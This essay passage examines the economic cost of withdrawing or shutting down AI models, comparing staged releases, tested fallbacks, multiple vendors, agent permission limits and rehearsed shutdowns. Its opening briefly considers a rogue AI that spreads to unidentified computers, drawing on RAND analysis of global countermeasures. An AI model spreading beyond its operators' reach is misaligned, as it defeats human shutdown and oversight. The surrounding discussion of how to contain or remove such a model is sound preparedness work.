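Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so nobody can stop one by pulling a single plug, as Axios points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The operator normally knows which computers are running the model and can shut it down on all of them. In an extreme case, though, a model might spread to computers that nobody had identified. Removing it could then mean shutting down the network too, and the cost would include the loss of everything else that uses it.

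Economists have estimated the cost of internet shutdowns because governments sometimes order them during protests or elections. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 cost at least $2.4 billion. In a 2016 report for Facebook, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million per 10 million people for each day of a shutdown.

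At Deloitte's rate, an internet shutdown across the United States would cost about $800 million a day, or roughly 1% of the country's daily output. That seems far too low for an economy in which payments, deliveries and hospital records depend on the internet. The estimate is ten years old and covers temporary shutdowns in one country while the rest of the world stays online. A global shutdown would also cut people off from many fallbacks, including other AI models and the staff who could help them recover.

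*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers only an AI that has spread around the world, or is likely to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It doesn't estimate the cost of a global internet shutdown, but concludes that one would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes. A more destructive measure could damage critical infrastructure and risk nuclear escalation, which makes it highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

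A network-wide shutdown does badly under the break-even rule because it would cost more than any removal described so far and might not reduce the probability of harm by much. It could even increase the danger if people lost the communications they needed to respond while the AI kept running. Vermeer concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such a situation and coordinate their plans before a crisis, because a country that acted alone at short notice would take large risks and probably fail.

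## What lowers the cost of a removal?

Developers and customers can make a removal cheaper by preparing for it. Each preparation reduces a different part of the cost, but costs something even if nobody ever removes the model.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it costs in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The number of users who have a faulty version | Most users get good versions later |
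| Fixed model version | Unplanned repairs after an update | A larger change when the version retires |
| Tested fallback model | The daily loss, recovery time and switching cost | Repeated tests and sometimes reserved computers |
| Several vendors | The daily loss when one vendor fails | More contracts, and fewer features that only one vendor offers |
| Manual work kept in practice | The daily loss when no model is available | Slower work during practice |
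| Limited permissions for agents | Cascades, and damage that remains after the agent stops | Staff time for approvals |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Recovery time | Staff time and short interruptions |

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to everyone else only if it works. Suppose a developer with 20 million users starts with 1% of them for a day. A faulty version would reach 200,000 people that day instead of 20 million, but the other 19.8 million would have to wait a day longer for a good one.

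Suppose a good version is worth $1 a day more to each user than the old one, and a faulty version costs each user $30 a day. Delaying a release to 19.8 million users by one day then costs $19.8 million if the version is good, and saves $594 million if it is faulty and the developer catches the fault in that time. The delay breaks even if one release in 31 is faulty, because delaying 30 good releases costs as much as catching one faulty release saves.

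A removal during the first stage also costs little, because the old version is still running for the other 99% of users and the first 200,000 have had no time to build anything that depends on the new one.

This calculation assumes that one day is enough to reveal the fault. A first stage would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes, because the file crashed computers. But suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations, and each user has one conversation a day. On the first day, the first stage would have only an 18% chance of producing even one dangerous answer, while a full release would produce about 20. The first group also has to resemble the rest of the users, because a group without hospitals can't reveal a fault that affects only medical notes.

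Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the trade-off between downtime and delay when ordinary software is released in stages. In their model, users find defects more slowly when fewer of them have the new version, so keeping the first stages small reduces downtime but delays finding and correcting defects. They doubt that one schedule suits everyone, because organisations differ in how much delay and downtime they will accept.

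*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) offers three ways to decide how fast to expand a rollout. A company can follow a timetable, include enough users to detect a problem statistically, or limit the number of users to control the risk. If it tracks several measures, such as errors and complaints, the statistical method uses the largest group size calculated for any of them, while the risk method uses the smallest. These methods can conflict when a fault is rare but severe, because finding it takes many users and limiting the harm requires few. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a timetable because it is the easiest to implement.

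### How often does a rollback work?

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollbacks on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. The researchers created new versions of each module, some with deliberate faults. After installing a new version, they added noise to the sensors, delayed the motors, rearranged the objects, or did all three. When monitoring software detected trouble, it tried to restore the previous version. About 80% of 240 rollbacks succeeded.

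A rollback counted as a success if it returned the arm to a safe, working state, even if it didn't undo anything the new version had done. The arm's performance at its tasks recovered only partly. The simulator can also restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something when the rollback starts. The 80% figure could therefore be too high for a real robot, and it can't be applied to a bank's language model.

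Rollbacks worked better when the researchers had prepared for them. Before installing a new version, they checked that the old one could still be reloaded and that the monitoring software could still detect known faults. Using their existing records, they estimated that the success rate would have fallen to 58% without this check. They also ran each new version alongside the old one on the same inputs, without letting the new one control the arm. This *shadow* test found 40% of the problems detected before installation, and tests in isolation had missed all of that 40%.

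The checks also held back improvements. In the final round, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks when every new version went straight into use, 67.4% with the checks, and 65.5% with its original software. With the checks, the arm kept only about a quarter of the gain, though the results varied so much that the gap between 72.9% and 67.4% could be due to chance. The safety benefit was much clearer, since 60% of the unchecked installations in that round led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none of the checked ones.

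Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found that preparing for a rollback can cost more than it saves. They studied models that make predictions from changing data, using 13 datasets. Their system tested each retrained model before switching to it, and went back to the old model if the new one did worse. They scored the system by its correct predictions minus the costs of retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

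Removing the trial stage, which also removed the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 sets when retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction. This may be because the trial delayed good models, while a bad one could be replaced at little cost. The full system beat three simpler policies on four of the sets, but only within a limited range of higher retraining costs.

These results are a poor guide for a developer worried about a catastrophe, because the score weights every wrong prediction equally. They apply better to a shop that predicts tomorrow's sales and can train a new model overnight.

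### Fixed versions and tested fallbacks

Many developers let customers request a particular dated version of a model, so that an update doesn't change the model's answers and break prompts that work. This gives customers more control over when to switch, but it only postpones the cost of switching, because the developer will eventually retire that version too. Customers may also keep using a faulty version after the developer has released a correction.

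Customers can cheaply reduce the work of switching by storing the model's name in one settings file and listing every task that depends on the model. The list should also record which tasks must continue during a removal.

A tested fallback can lower the cost much more. In the earlier example, losing the assistant cost the electricity supplier $70,000, which included $1,500 a day for 20 days and $40,000 for switching. Suppose the supplier keeps a second model ready, with its own prompts and test results. It then recovers in two days and spends $7,000 on switching, so the removal costs $10,000.

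The supplier has to test the fallback on its own work before an emergency, because the fallback may not work. Verint rejected two models because they couldn't reliably produce the format its software needed. The supplier also has to repeat the tests, because developers retire fallback models too. Google, for example, replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after only eight weeks.

### When a second vendor doesn't help

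A second AI vendor is a reliable backup only if it fails independently of the first. The overlapping outages of September 2026 showed that a company can lose several vendors at once. Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, cautions that the outages don't prove the vendors share a single weak point, but notes that vendors with separate computers may still depend on the same cloud company, internet address service or login provider.

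Many companies may not know what their AI systems depend on. In a 2026 survey that IBM conducted with Oxford Economics, only 9% of 1,000 executives said they had an excellent understanding of those dependencies.

Which backup works also depends on why the model has gone:

| Backup | The main cloud fails | The developer withdraws one model | A government bars the developer | Regulators withdraw every leading model |
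|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another cloud | Works | Usually fails | Fails | Fails |
| Older model from the same developer, on the same cloud | Fails | Usually works | Fails | May work |
| Another developer's model on the same cloud | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Another developer's model on another cloud | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Works | Works | Works | Works, unless the order covers it |
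| People and older software | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly |

A customer that buys access to the same Claude model through two clouds is protected if one of them fails. It would still have lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic cut off everyone's access.

The table doesn't account for competitors' spare capacity. Suppose one developer answers 50 million requests a day, two competitors answer 25 million each, and each competitor has enough computers to handle 20% more. If the first developer has to withdraw its models, the competitors can take on only 10 million of its 50 million daily requests. The other 40 million will go unanswered, even if every customer has tested its fallback.

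Automatic switching can make this worse. Info-Tech warns that software that redirects or repeats requests without limits can overload the remaining vendors. Retrying each of the 40 million unanswered requests three times would add 120 million requests, and those vendors' existing customers may lose service too. A customer can avoid the queue by paying a vendor to reserve capacity, but the vendor can't promise the same computers to everyone.

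Using several vendors doesn't lower the cost of a removal when all their models share the flaw that prompted it. If regulators withdrew every model that could find a certain kind of software vulnerability, a customer with contracts at three developers could lose all three models on the same day. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers could keep running because nobody can recall it.

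### Manual work and limits on agents

Staff who can still do the work by hand don't depend on any AI vendor. In the earlier call centre example, 60 workers could answer 1,000 customers a day with a model and 600 without it. Suppose each worker goes without the model one day in 20 to stay in practice, so three are working without it on any given day. Those three each answer 10 customers instead of about 17, and the centre answers 980 instead of 1,000.

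That 2% loss helps the staff keep their skills, but it doesn't replace the 40 workers who left when the centre adopted the model. So the centre still has to decide in advance which 600 customers it would help first.

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the damage left after someone switches it off. The electricity supplier's faulty assistant moved 400 households to the wrong tariff on Monday, and staff noticed on Wednesday. If the assistant had been limited to 20 changes a day without a person's approval, it would have moved about 40 households by Wednesday. The supplier could also delay refunds by a day so staff could cancel wrong ones before the money was sent. Giving each agent its own credentials lets staff revoke its access without stopping other programs.

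These limits take up staff time. If customers ask for 200 genuine tariff changes a day, someone has to approve 180 of them, which takes six hours at two minutes each. The supplier may therefore want tight limits when a new version arrives and looser ones once it has worked for a few months.

### What developers and customers can agree in advance

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers plan for a removal before they need one, by writing down what would trigger it and who can order it, and by training staff on the most likely and most serious cases. Developers could give many people the authority to order a removal. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and Amazon's customer support staff can withdraw a product from sale. Sharing authority makes a developer less likely to wait for one executive to respond, but it also lets more people raise a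 false alarm.

They also recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in advance. The developer might keep an approved list of customers that retain access, or offer an earlier model. If it does neither, the customer could go back to using other software or having people do the work. Contracts should require a fallback plan, and the developer should know which customers to contact first.

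If a customer gets the model through a software company, as the hospitals did in the example of the lost decimal point, that company would have to pass on both the requirement and the warning.

Restricting access to a list of approved customers isn't always safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the company cuts off even these customers because attackers could break into their accounts. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that customers may promise to maintain a backup and then neglect it. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

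If a contract makes a developer pay customers for every hour of downtime, the developer has a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest exceptions to these payments in extraordinary cases. Such an exception moves part of the cost from the developer to its customers, who already bear most of it, and doesn't lower the total.

Another proposal is for developers to share the cost. Shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs, and AI companies could do the same for withdrawals they are required to make. The club would need rules to stop careless companies from relying on the contributions of careful ones.

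O'Brien and colleagues based much of this advice on cybersecurity practice and don't estimate how much money it would save. Developers' public promises about continuity are narrower and mostly concern notice before a planned retirement. The safety frameworks that California and New York require don't have to cover how customers would keep working after a shutdown.

### How many organisations have rehearsed?

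In a 2026 poll of people who audit, secure or manage computer systems, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*). Another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process (IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*).

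The ISACA poll also found that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed it could do so within an hour. Only 12% had a documented process that they tested regularly, so at least a fifth of all respondents believed they could stop a system within an hour without having such a process. Some of them may be right, because turning off one feature can be easy. These answers cover only the time needed to stop the AI, not the recovery time.

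A survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers found a similar gap. According to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. A third had only partial control over the use of agentic AI. Keepit, which ran the survey, sells backup services, so it benefits if companies worry about recovery. Monthly testing is also a strict standard, and the other 68% would include any company that tests every three months.

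In IBM's survey, 71% of executives said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model. TechInformed reports that 81% expected a seven-day outage at that vendor to have a severe or critical effect. These are predictions about an event most of these executives have probably never experienced. IBM also sells products and advice to companies that want more control over their AI. None of these surveys reports how many companies have tested a fallback model on their own work.

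### When is readiness worth its price?

Suppose the electricity supplier turns off its assistant for one day every three months to rehearse a removal. At $1,500 a day, this costs $6,000 a year. Repeated tests of the fallback model add $4,000 and reserved capacity adds $2,000, for a total of $12,000 a year. These preparations cut the cost of a removal from $70,000 to $10,000, so they pay for themselves if the supplier faces at least one such removal every five years.

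Emergency removals may be rarer than that, but the tests also save work when a developer retires a model on schedule. Verint replaces each model it depends on about once a year. The executives in IBM's survey reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, most often because of vendors' service failures and retirements. Many were probably too short or minor to justify switching, so they shouldn't all count as removals.

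To switch vendors quickly, a company may avoid features that only one vendor offers, such as a particular fine-tuning service. Avoiding them can cost more than tests and spare capacity. If those features would make the supplier's assistant 10% more valuable, going without them costs $500 a day, or $125,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the $70,000 the supplier would lose in an unprepared removal. It would do better to use the features and keep a simpler version of the assistant for emergencies.

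A company deciding how much to prepare for a removal will probably count only its own losses. Its customers also benefit if it recovers quickly, and so do the people a removal would protect, because a regulator can more easily justify removing a dangerous model when its users have a substitute. Companies aren't paid for these benefits, so they are likely to prepare too little unless someone requires it, as financial regulators in Europe and Britain do for banks.
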